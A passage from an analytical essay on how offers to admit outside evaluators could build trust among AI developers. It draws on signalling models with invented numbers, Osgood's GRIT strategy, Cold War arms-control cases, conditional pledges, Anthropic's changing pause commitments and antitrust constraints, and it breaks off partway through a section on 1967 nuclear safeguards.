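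CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a penalty if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. A company that builds an expensive testing laboratory shows that it can afford one and wants to look safe, but a careless company might want to look safe just as much.

Small gestures may do little to change a rival's beliefs. In experiments, Quek found that low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones when the cost was sunk, paid in instalments or incurred only if the sender broke a promise. These costs raised credibility only when they were high, whereas reducible costs raised it even when they were low. If these results carry over to AI, a modest pledge of access could earn a company no more trust than a statement that costs it nothing.

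### When do only honest parties accept?

A party is honest here if its conduct matches its claims. Let *e* be the ordinary burden of inspection, such as staff time and leaked secrets, and *b* the benefit of being trusted. Inspectors find and report any wrongdoing with probability *q*, in which case the party suffers a loss *L*, which includes any trust it forfeits.

An honest party accepts inspection if *b* is greater than *e*. A dishonest party bears the same exposure and also an expected loss of *qL*, so it accepts only if *b* is greater than *e* + *qL*. Acceptance therefore separates the two when

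*e* < *b* < *e* + *qL*

With the invented values *e* = 2, *b* = 5 and *L* = 20, the honest party gains 3 by accepting. The dishonest party's expected loss is 2 + 20*q*, which exceeds its benefit of 5 only if *q*, the chance that inspectors expose wrongdoing, is above 0.15. If *q* is 20%, the dishonest party expects a net loss of 1 and refuses. If *q* is 10%, it expects a net gain of 1 and accepts, so a rival can no longer use the offer to tell the honest party from the dishonest one.

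Even words alone can be credible. According to the essay *an illicit theory of costly signaling*, people usually believe someone who claims to have a swimming pool because a liar has some probability *q* of being found out and punished. A developer's claims about its training runs are much harder to check, so *q* is low until the developer lets inspectors in.

Rewriting the condition as *q* > (*b* − *e*)/*L* shows that anything that makes inspection more attractive to honest parties also makes it more attractive to dishonest ones. If customers and governments reward trust more and *b* rises from 5 to 8, *q* must exceed 0.3. If managed access protects secrets better and *e* falls from 2 to 1, *q* must exceed 0.2. Both changes may be worthwhile, but they require inspectors who are better at catching dishonest parties.

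A heavier penalty can partly make up for weak detection. With *q* at 0.1, a loss above 30 would deter the dishonest party. But a heavy penalty can also deter honest parties, because inspectors sometimes accuse them wrongly. Suppose the chance of a false accusation is 5%. If *L* is 40, the honest party's expected cost is 4 and the dishonest party's is 6, so only the honest party accepts. If *L* is 80, the honest party's expected cost rises to 6 and it refuses as well.

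The host's control over publication matters as much as the inspectors' skill. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding wrongdoing but the host can keep half of those findings out of the report, *q* is only 0.125. In the original example, a dishonest host could then gain by admitting even quite competent inspectors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. The White House Accord's commitment to outside scrutiny looks easy to fake because it is loosely worded.

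### How much should a rival's belief change?

Real offers rarely separate honest parties from dishonest ones perfectly. Some honest parties refuse inspection because their secrets are unusually valuable, and some dishonest ones accept because they think they can hide the evidence. A rival therefore has to estimate how likely it is that a party is honest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival gains 3 from matching the offer if the first mover is honest and loses 4 if not. If the rival believes with probability *p* that the first mover is honest, its expected gain from matching is 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4. It should match only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

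The rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the other party is honest. It expects that 90% of honest parties and 30% of dishonest ones would accept inspection. Of 100 such parties, 40 are honest and 36 of those accept, while 60 are dishonest and 18 of those accept. Honest parties make up 36 of the 54 that accept, so when the other party accepts, the rival raises its estimate to 67% and reciprocates.

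Now suppose the rival thinks 80% of dishonest parties would accept, perhaps because the inspection looks superficial. Of the 60 dishonest parties, 48 accept. Only 36 of the 84 that accept are honest, so the rival's belief that the party is honest barely rises, to 0.43, and the rival stays closed. With these numbers, the rival should match only if it thinks fewer than 45% of dishonest parties would accept.

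The same offer can also persuade one rival but fail with another that is slightly more suspicious to begin with. With the more favourable acceptance rates of 90% and 30%, a rival whose initial trust was 0.3 would reach only 0.56, just short of what it needs.

### What inspectors find afterwards

A sunk cost gives observers no new information once the signaller has incurred it, but inspection can keep producing evidence for as long as it lasts. That evidence may persuade a rival even if the offer did not.

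Of the 84 parties that accepted, 36 were honest and 48 were not. Suppose the inspectors prove more thorough than the dishonest parties expected, and catch half of them without wrongly accusing anyone. Of the 60 parties that receive a clean report, 36 are honest, so the rival's belief that such a party is honest rises to 0.6, and the rival can now match. If the inspectors had caught only a tenth of the dishonest parties, a clean report would have raised that belief to just 0.45.

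A distinction that Spence takes from an earlier book by Jervis helps to explain the difference. *Signals* are things a job applicant can alter, such as education, while *indices* are things the applicant cannot, such as age. The decision to admit inspectors is a signal, but last year's training logs are closer to an index, provided that nobody has tampered with them.

Some observers can use the evidence better than others. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, study a version of Spence's model in which employers also have direct but imperfect information about workers, and some employers know more than others. Similarly, a competing AI developer can probably judge a published inspection report's technical account of a monitoring system better than most customers can.

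Evidence matters even more when a party doesn't know whether its own claims are true. Signalling models usually assume that the sender knows what kind of party it is, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that its safeguards work and be wrong. For example, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that outsiders could not have inferred from OpenAI's willingness to invite inspection.

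### Kydd's account of reassurance

In the example above, only the rival has doubts. Usually each side doubts the other and fears that the other will take advantage of its openness. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the argument in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out and tested the model.

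Two players meet twice, and each chooses both times whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is *benign*, and prefers cooperating with a cooperative partner, or *hostile*, and prefers exploiting one. The payoffs in the second round are:

| What happens | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
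| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Two benign players are in an assurance game, and two hostile ones are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a number *α*, which measures how much is at stake. If the stakes are very low, a hostile player cooperates in the first round to win trust and exploit it in the second. If they are very high, even a benign player won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign players cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

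The limits of this middle range follow from the payoffs. Let *t* be the probability that each player initially gives to the other being benign. Cooperating in the first round costs a hostile player *α* whatever the other does, and gains it 2 in the second round if the other is benign. It therefore won't imitate a benign player if *α* is above 2*t*. A benign player gains *α* by cooperating with another benign player and loses *α* by cooperating with a hostile one, so when *t* is below one half its expected loss is *α*(1 − 2*t*). It too stands to gain 2*t* in the second round. First-round cooperation therefore identifies benign players when

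2*t* < *α* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

If *t* is 0.4, any stakes between 0.8 and 4 will work. If *t* is 0.1, the stakes must lie between 0.2 and 0.25.

These figures help settle a dispute that Yoder and Haynes describe. Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, say reassurance faces a "Goldilocks problem" because conditions are rarely right for a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but not too much for a state to send it. Kydd replies that suitable stakes always exist, however little the players trust each other. Kydd is right with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow when trust is low. Bitter rivals would have to choose stakes within that range while guessing at each other's payoffs.

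For inspection, the stakes are the value of what the first visit exposes. Opening an empty warehouse proves nothing, but opening an entire weapons programme to an enemy may be reckless. Under the model, the host does better to start with a site that matters but whose compromise it could withstand.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

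However, the effect was much weaker than the theory implies. When initial trust was lowest, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. The test was also fairly easy, because the players knew the payoffs and the odds, which real rivals have to guess. But the players could not talk to each other, whereas states and companies can explain what they are doing and why.

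### An offer from a party with little to hide

A company that already publishes much of its safety work may give up very little by admitting inspectors, so sceptics could reasonably ask why its offer should impress anyone.

Spence's model answers part of this objection, because a signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest party would lose by making the same offer. If exposure causes no loss in the earlier example, so that *e* is 0, acceptance still separates honest from dishonest parties, but the inspectors have to be better, with *q* above 0.25 instead of 0.15. Quek's experiments also suggest that observers may give little credit to a signal when the sender loses little by sending it, even when they should logically give it some.

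The objection holds if the company lets inspectors see only what is already public or what nobody doubted. Inspectors then have almost no chance of finding the wrongdoing that worries its rivals, and a dishonest company can accept inspection as readily as an honest one.

A refusal is also harder to interpret when inspection harms some developers more than others. Exposure might do 2 units of harm to the first mover but 6 to a rival whose lead depends on one secret design. If trust is worth 5 units to each, the rival will refuse even if it is completely honest. Other developers' silence after Anthropic's pledge is therefore weak evidence that they have something to hide. A first mover could even offer inspection partly because it knows that matching the offer would hurt its competitors more, and competitors who suspect this will discount the offer.

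A signal can also lose its meaning as it spreads. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* raises the question of how meanings shift in response to perverse incentives. If customers come to expect every AI company to have embedded evaluators, some companies will look for the least demanding arrangement they can call "embedded evaluators".

### Rivals who see weakness or propaganda

A hostile rival may not interpret the offer the way the models assume. Larson argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policymakers misjudge each other's motives, and that distrust can lead them to dismiss cooperative signals. In his work on misperception, Jervis describes the related fear that an aggressor will see a concession as weakness and demand more.

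These two readings need different replies. A rival that sees propaganda thinks a dishonest party would have made the same offer. In the earlier example, if the rival believes that 90% of both honest and dishonest parties would accept, its belief stays at 0.4. Soviet leaders reacted in roughly this way to Open Skies, the 1955 American proposal for mutual aerial inspection, which they treated as a cover for espionage. The first mover can respond by letting the rival choose some of the inspectors or the places they visit, since offering that would be much riskier for a dishonest party.

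A rival may fully believe that the first mover is honest and still see its offer as a sign of weakness. Such a rival concludes that a competitor so eager for mutual restraint will give up more under pressure, or will slow down and let the rival take the lead. Better evidence of honesty won't change that conclusion, so the first mover can only limit what the rival could exploit and keep the ability to respond if the rival tries to exploit it.

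Larson notes that domestic political structures often encourage leaders to promote distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their own rule. Such a leader may understand the signal and reject it anyway. The offer could still persuade allies, legislators or customers, whose opinion may matter more to an AI company than a competitor's.

A signal can change a rival's beliefs despite distrust. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, players became more confident that a partner was benign after the partner cooperated, and the increase was larger when more had been at stake. This held at every level of initial trust, although the players were students whom a computer had just paired, so they had no history of enmity to overcome. Larson's remedies for distrust are step-by-step agreements that test the other side's good faith at limited risk, and unilateral concessions like those made in sequence under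 the strategy called GRIT.

CSET warns that officials may misinterpret signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology. It recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in focused dialogues with competitor nations, so that each side can learn beforehand how the other would interpret them.

### Honest now, but what about later?

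Inspectors can establish what a party is doing, but rivals often care more about what it will do in a few years. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that intentions can change when new people take charge or when the same people gain more power, which they call the *type shift* problem. A *power shift* is a further problem, because a penalty that deters a state today may be trivial to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger.

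Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint in this situation. A state that means to dominate others has even more to gain from calming their fears than a restrained state does, so it will accept at least as large a sunk cost to look harmless. This makes *b* larger for the dishonest party in the separation condition. If trust is worth 9 to the dishonest party and 5 to the honest one, *q* must exceed 0.35 instead of 0.15.

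A party that plans to cheat but hasn't yet done so is even harder to detect. Inspectors can't find wrongdoing that hasn't happened, so *q* is zero for now and the party accepts inspection on the same terms as an honest one. A single inspection, however thorough, therefore can't distinguish between them.

Continuing access is more useful than a single visit because inspectors who stay can notice when the host's conduct changes, without having to judge its intentions. If the host expels them, that is also a warning. Patell and Guest similarly argue that continuous diplomacy can renew assurances and provide evidence that aims have not shifted. But a warning helps only if rivals still have time to act on it, and they will have less time the faster AI advances.

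A party can also give itself a reason to stay honest. In one of their more speculative suggestions, Patell and Guest propose that a government place assets in escrow and get them back only if it keeps its commitment. This is a reducible cost, the type that worked even at low levels in Quek's experiments. An AI company could similarly deposit money that it gets back only if evaluators confirm that they had the promised access for the full period. The difficulty is making the deposit large enough to outweigh what the company could gain by breaking its word.

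Even permanent inspectors would struggle to prove that nothing is hidden elsewhere. Patell and Guest note that an adversary would have to believe it knew about every highly capable AI system, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. An evaluator inside one company can examine the models it is shown much more easily than it can rule out a secret one.

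Rivals may not need certainty, however. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in their confidence might then be enough to prevent a war, and it might only have to last until the strategic situation changed. The rival in the earlier example likewise matched the offer when it believed there was a 0.67 probability that the first mover was honest.

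## Should an offer be unconditional, gradual or conditional on rivals?

A party that wants its rivals to admit inspectors can open up fully regardless of what they do, open up a little and see whether they respond, or promise to open up only if they do the same. The more an offer depends on rivals, the less its maker risks, but the easier it becomes for everyone to wait for someone else to act. Cold War strategists studied this trade-off, mainly for arms cuts, and economists have since studied it for goods such as clean air, which benefit even those who don't contribute.

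### Osgood's gradual first moves

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gradual approach in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked threats from the other, while each waited for the other to make concessions. He argued that one side could reverse it by taking a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement. He called this strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

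Under GRIT, the initiator announces each step before taking it and presents it as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension. This makes it harder for a rival to dismiss the step as an accident or a budget cut. In the announcement, the initiator also invites the rival to reciprocate, but doesn't make the step depend on the answer. Under the rules quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the initiator asks only for reciprocation "in some form", so a state that opens a laboratory might get a troop cut in return.

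The initiator then does what it announced, on schedule. Osgood wanted initiatives to continue for a considerable time even if the rival did nothing or tension rose elsewhere. A distrustful rival will probably ignore the first step, and giving up at once would confirm the rival's suspicions.

The rival must also be able to check each step. Offers of inspection make this easier, because the concession is letting people check. But the rival still needs to learn what the inspectors saw, so a visit without published findings may achieve little.

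In Osgood's proposal, the initiator keeps the means to defend itself, so that no single step is disastrous if the rival exploits it. Anthropic similarly protects itself by withholding most details of its models' architecture from METR. Osgood's initiator also takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. If it lets the rival visit a laboratory and the rival allows a visit in return, it might open a weapons plant next. If the rival doesn't respond, the initiator keeps its offers small.

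Some of Osgood's other rules suit inspection less well. He wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, and he didn't want the rival to predict the next one before it was announced. But evaluators need time to prepare, and their findings are easier to compare if the terms stay the same.

Anthropic's September 2026 pledge follows only part of this scheme. Amodei made it publicly and without waiting for rivals, but he started with a demanding standard and said nothing about going further if they responded.

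### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

*Tit-for-tat* is a simpler strategy for repeated games. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A rival can exploit such a player only once before the player retaliates, and the player resumes cooperating as soon as the rival does. But if two tit-for-tat players have both stopped cooperating, they will keep copying each other's refusals forever. Osgood designed GRIT, in which the initiator keeps making small offers, for this kind of deadlock.

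The invented payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma can show what this persistence costs. When both sides stay closed, each gets 1 per round. If A opens alone for two rounds, it gets 0 in each and loses 2 in total. If B then opens as well, A gets 3 per round instead of 1. Suppose that B does this with probability *r* and that mutual openness then lasts *n* rounds. A's expected gain is 2*nr*, which exceeds its loss of 2 if

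*r* > 1/*n*

If mutual openness would last ten rounds, A should make the attempt as long as it sees more than a 10% chance that B will follow.

B gets 4 per round while A is open alone and only 3 if it reciprocates, so B has no reason to follow if it expects A to stay open regardless. GRIT reduces this temptation by keeping unmatched steps small. If A opens at a tenth of full scale, it loses 0.2 rather than 2 over two unmatched rounds. B gets 1.3 per round by holding out, well below the 3 it could get if reciprocating leads to full openness. But the steps can't be too small, because in Kydd's reassurance model a hostile player readily imitates a friendly one when little is at stake.

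### What the laboratory experiments found

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experimental evidence on GRIT in 1978. Many of the experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a student seemed to be playing another person, but the experimenters had fixed the partner's strategy in advance. They could vary whether the partner announced its moves, kept its word or could retaliate, and count how often the student cooperated.

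Lindskold concluded that the results supported the main steps of GRIT. Students cooperated more when their partner announced it would cooperate and then did. Repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and students were less inclined to exploit a partner with equal power. In later experiments of his own, Lindskold found that players cooperated more with a partner that followed GRIT than with one that played tit-for-tat.

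These experiments support Osgood's individual rules better than his hopes for international politics. The students played for small stakes and had no allies or voters to satisfy. Their partner also followed its programme perfectly, whereas a real government may misread a response or lose patience after an election.

### Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not do so. The pledge took effect at once but was conditional, since a Soviet test would have ended it. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed on a "hotline" between their capitals. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test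 in the atmosphere while a treaty was being negotiated, and the two countries and Britain signed the treaty that August.

Neither side needed inspectors to check this restraint, since other countries can detect the radioactive debris from atmospheric explosions. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the two sides had failed to agree on inspections for them. The treaty left underground testing legal.

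The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world test of unilateral initiatives in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He argued that the initiatives worked so well that the US government grew uneasy. The Soviet Union began making its own offers, which the Americans had to match or weaken the new mood. West Germany and other allies objected, an election year was approaching, and by autumn the process had stalled. An offer that draws reciprocation can therefore put pressure on the party that made it, so a government should decide in advance how far it is willing to go.

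It is doubtful that this was much of an experiment. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Unplanned steps can still work, but their effect is hard to isolate because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. The United States had also completed a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, so it gave up little by suspending them. Kennedy's announcement probably helped two governments that already wanted a limited agreement to reach one quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a first move can win over a government that doesn't want an agreement.

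### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

President George H. W. Bush made a larger offer on 27 September 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup and American officials worried about who would control its nuclear weapons. He announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Soviet leaders to take similar steps, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced them on 5 October. The exchange took eight days, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken about nine years to negotiate.

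The two presidents were able to move this quickly partly because they left out inspection. A warhead in a depot cannot be seen from outside, so neither country could confirm that the other had kept its promises. American officials later accused Russia, which had taken over the Soviet commitments, of failing to fulfil all of them. Russia rejected the charge, and the initiatives included no agreed way to settle the dispute.

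Unilateral steps can thus produce large and rapid concessions when both sides fear the same thing, but without inspection, confidence in those concessions may fade once the fear has passed. An AI company's promise to delay a training run resembles the pledges of 1991 more than Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests. Competitors can't observe a training run from outside, as other countries could observe atmospheric tests, so the company's promise needs inspectors.

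### Promises that bind only if others join

Some parties will never go first, however small the step. They may still agree to a conditional commitment, because they give up nothing if their rivals refuse. An *assurance contract* combines several such commitments, so that each becomes binding only if enough parties make one. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, collecting the money only if a project reaches its target.

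A binding contract can solve a prisoner's dilemma that a first move cannot. Suppose B has signed a contract to admit inspectors if, and only if, A signs too. With the earlier payoffs, A gets 3 if it signs and 1 if it refuses, because B then stays closed as well. A can no longer get 4 by staying closed while B opens. This works only if the contract is enforced, because otherwise A could sign and then refuse to admit inspectors.

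Contracts can also help when companies prefer openness but differ on how many others must open up too. Suppose there are three developers. A and B will each admit inspectors if at least one other developer does, and C will do so only if both others do. If each waits for its condition to be met, none will admit inspectors, even though all three would like to be open together.

Now suppose each of the three signs a binding pledge stating its condition and gives it to a neutral administrator. The administrator looks for the largest group whose conditions would all be met if its members opened together. A and B each need at least one other to open, and C needs two, so all three conditions are met if all three open. The pledges therefore take effect on the same day, and nobody has to open alone.

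In this example, A could also have started the process by opening unconditionally. B would have followed, then C. But if B, like C, needs two others to open, nobody follows an unconditional offer from A. The table compares the two cases.

| How many others A, B and C need | A opens unconditionally | All three sign binding pledges | A and B sign but C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 1 and 2** | B follows, then C | All three open | A and B open |
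| **1, 2 and 2** | A remains alone | All three open | Nobody opens |

Binding pledges work in both cases, but they can easily fail when their conditions are demanding. In the second case, a refusal by C alone keeps everyone closed to inspectors. Developers that want the arrangement to survive a holdout should therefore make their pledges conditional on as few partners as they can accept.

Experiments suggest that many people will make conditional pledges. In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave students in groups of four 20 tokens each. Every token a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. A student therefore earned more by keeping each token, but if all four contributed everything, each would get 32 tokens instead of 20. Each of the 44 students stated in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the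 others, and this schedule was binding for one randomly chosen member of each group. Half the students contributed more as the others contributed more. About 30% contributed nothing, regardless of what the others did.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested a mechanism closer to the three-company example. Their players could pledge to contribute if at least a certain number of people contributed in total. Groups using these pledges contributed more than groups whose members just chose whether to contribute. However, the experimenters enforced every pledge automatically and counted contributions without error, whereas AI companies would need someone to decide whether a rival had really admitted inspectors.

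### How conditional offers fail

The simplest way for a conditional offer to fail is that everyone waits for others to act first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, so the treaty is not in force three decades later, even though most countries have joined. The condition protects each state from being bound while an important rival is not, but it also gives every named state a veto.

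A condition can also be too vague for anyone to know how to meet it. In March 2007, European Union leaders committed the EU to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". The EU put no number on either word and would judge for itself whether others had done enough. It never raised its 2020 target to 30%.

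The EU's offer was still better designed than a purely conditional one, because the 20% commitment remained when the condition went unmet. The extra ten percentage points were the weak part. They may have been too small to change policy in Washington or Beijing, and an interested government could not have worked out what it had to do to get them.

A conditional pledge to admit evaluators could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a developer promised to give outsiders employee-like access as soon as OpenAI did. OpenAI could point to the pilot it began in November 2026, while the developer could cite the assessors who said the pilot fell short of that standard. A usable condition would state how many evaluators are admitted, how long they stay and what they may see, and name an outsider to decide whether the rival has met it.

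### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

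The new condition depended on rivals' progress rather than their willingness to pause. A competitor close behind Anthropic could not trigger a pause by offering to stop as well, so it had no offer to reciprocate. Defenders of version 3.0 point out that it sets out the safeguards the whole industry would need and seeks outside review. Those provisions may help build support for regulation, but they are no substitute for an offer to stop if others stop.

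Anthropic came closer to making such an offer in a June 2026 essay, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead, and might let the least cautious developers catch up. If that is right, a conditional commitment suits a pause better than an unconditional one.

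Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but its own statement left all three largely open. Anthropic didn't say which developers counted as "near the frontier" or what evidence would prove that they had stopped, and "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, calls the statement a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because one rival will always refuse. The post overstates the condition, which covered only leading developers, but one of them could still refuse.

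In November 2026, Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. A company under commercial pressure has reasons to postpone that conclusion, so a promise to stop that depends on the company's own belief gives rivals little assurance. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. With a clear answer, rivals would know whether their cooperation could change Anthropic's decision.

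The same essay announced smaller steps that Anthropic would take alone. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. These steps resemble Osgood's because they are modest and were announced publicly.

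The two steps are less convincing on how easily they can be checked. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are complete. The criticism is fair, but the blog also notes that in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month. An embedded evaluator with access to training schedules could check both steps.

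### Why antitrust law favours separate promises

Antitrust law may make the binding pledges in the three-company example hard for real competitors to use. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat some kinds, including bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means without considering the justification.

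A joint pause could fall into the second category, because companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Felstead doubts that a safety argument would succeed even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, calling the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic AI risks, but years of litigation and the risk of triple damages could deter even companies that would eventually win.

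A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it runs little risk under Section 1. Felstead applies this reasoning to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all sign an agreement to pause. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.

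Firm commitments, duties to notify others, verification and penalties for cheating make a joint pause more credible, but as Felstead points out, they also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Admitting inspectors carries much less legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, notes that embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate. Anthropic and OpenAI could each make the promise separately, even on the same day. The firm makes a similar distinction for safety work, where a court would view a promise to fund research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

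A public conditional pledge falls somewhere in between. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how the company would end a price war with its only rival. A pledge to pause if a rival pauses could raise a similar suspicion, but a pledge to admit evaluators if a rival does should raise less, because inspection doesn't by itself restrict prices or output. The risk would grow if the evaluators could delay a release.

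### The exemption Amodei wants

The second step of Amodei's plan, coordination between companies in democratic countries, would need more legal freedom than the first. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Constantin, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, Amodei mentions government mediation as an alternative to a waiver.

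Constantin points out that the European Union cannot grant an equivalent waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. An American waiver would therefore leave companies that operate in Europe exposed to European competition law.

Opponents suspect that the largest companies would use safety talks to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing the frontier would benefit established developers at the expense of new ones. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. This is a serious objection to limits on pace, because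 the leading company gains from any rule that preserves current positions. It is a weaker objection to admitting evaluators, although a small developer could struggle to pay for a demanding evaluation programme.

Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier, more modest request from Anthropic for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law allows. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors on 23 February 2026, according to a submission by the Mercatus Center. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could model a safe harbour on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

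Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. If a law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Until such a law exists, a developer that wants rivals to admit inspectors can lawfully go first, publish its terms and invite the others to follow.

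## When did states' offers of inspection lead others to accept it?

In two cases, a government offered to let outsiders inspect its own nuclear plants, and others then accepted inspection of theirs. In 1967 the United States promised to open its civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, and industrial countries that had resisted such inspections agreed to them. In 1987 Argentina showed Brazil's president a uranium plant that it had kept from international inspectors, and Brazil opened its own plant to Argentina nine months later. Other pressures favored the same result in both cases, so it is hard to tell how much the first move contributed. Kennedy's suspension of nuclear tests and the arms cuts of 1991 also drew quick responses, but neither involved inspectors.

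### The complaint that Johnson answered

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would accept *safeguards* on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries that already had nuclear weapons would not have to accept safeguards.

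Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons, West Germany among them, objected. According to a State Department history, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, they worried that inspectors might make plants less efficient and might learn trade secrets from their buildings and records. A West German reactor builder, for example, would have foreign officials in its factory while an American firm bidding for the same export contract would not. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear powers into the treaty. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle.

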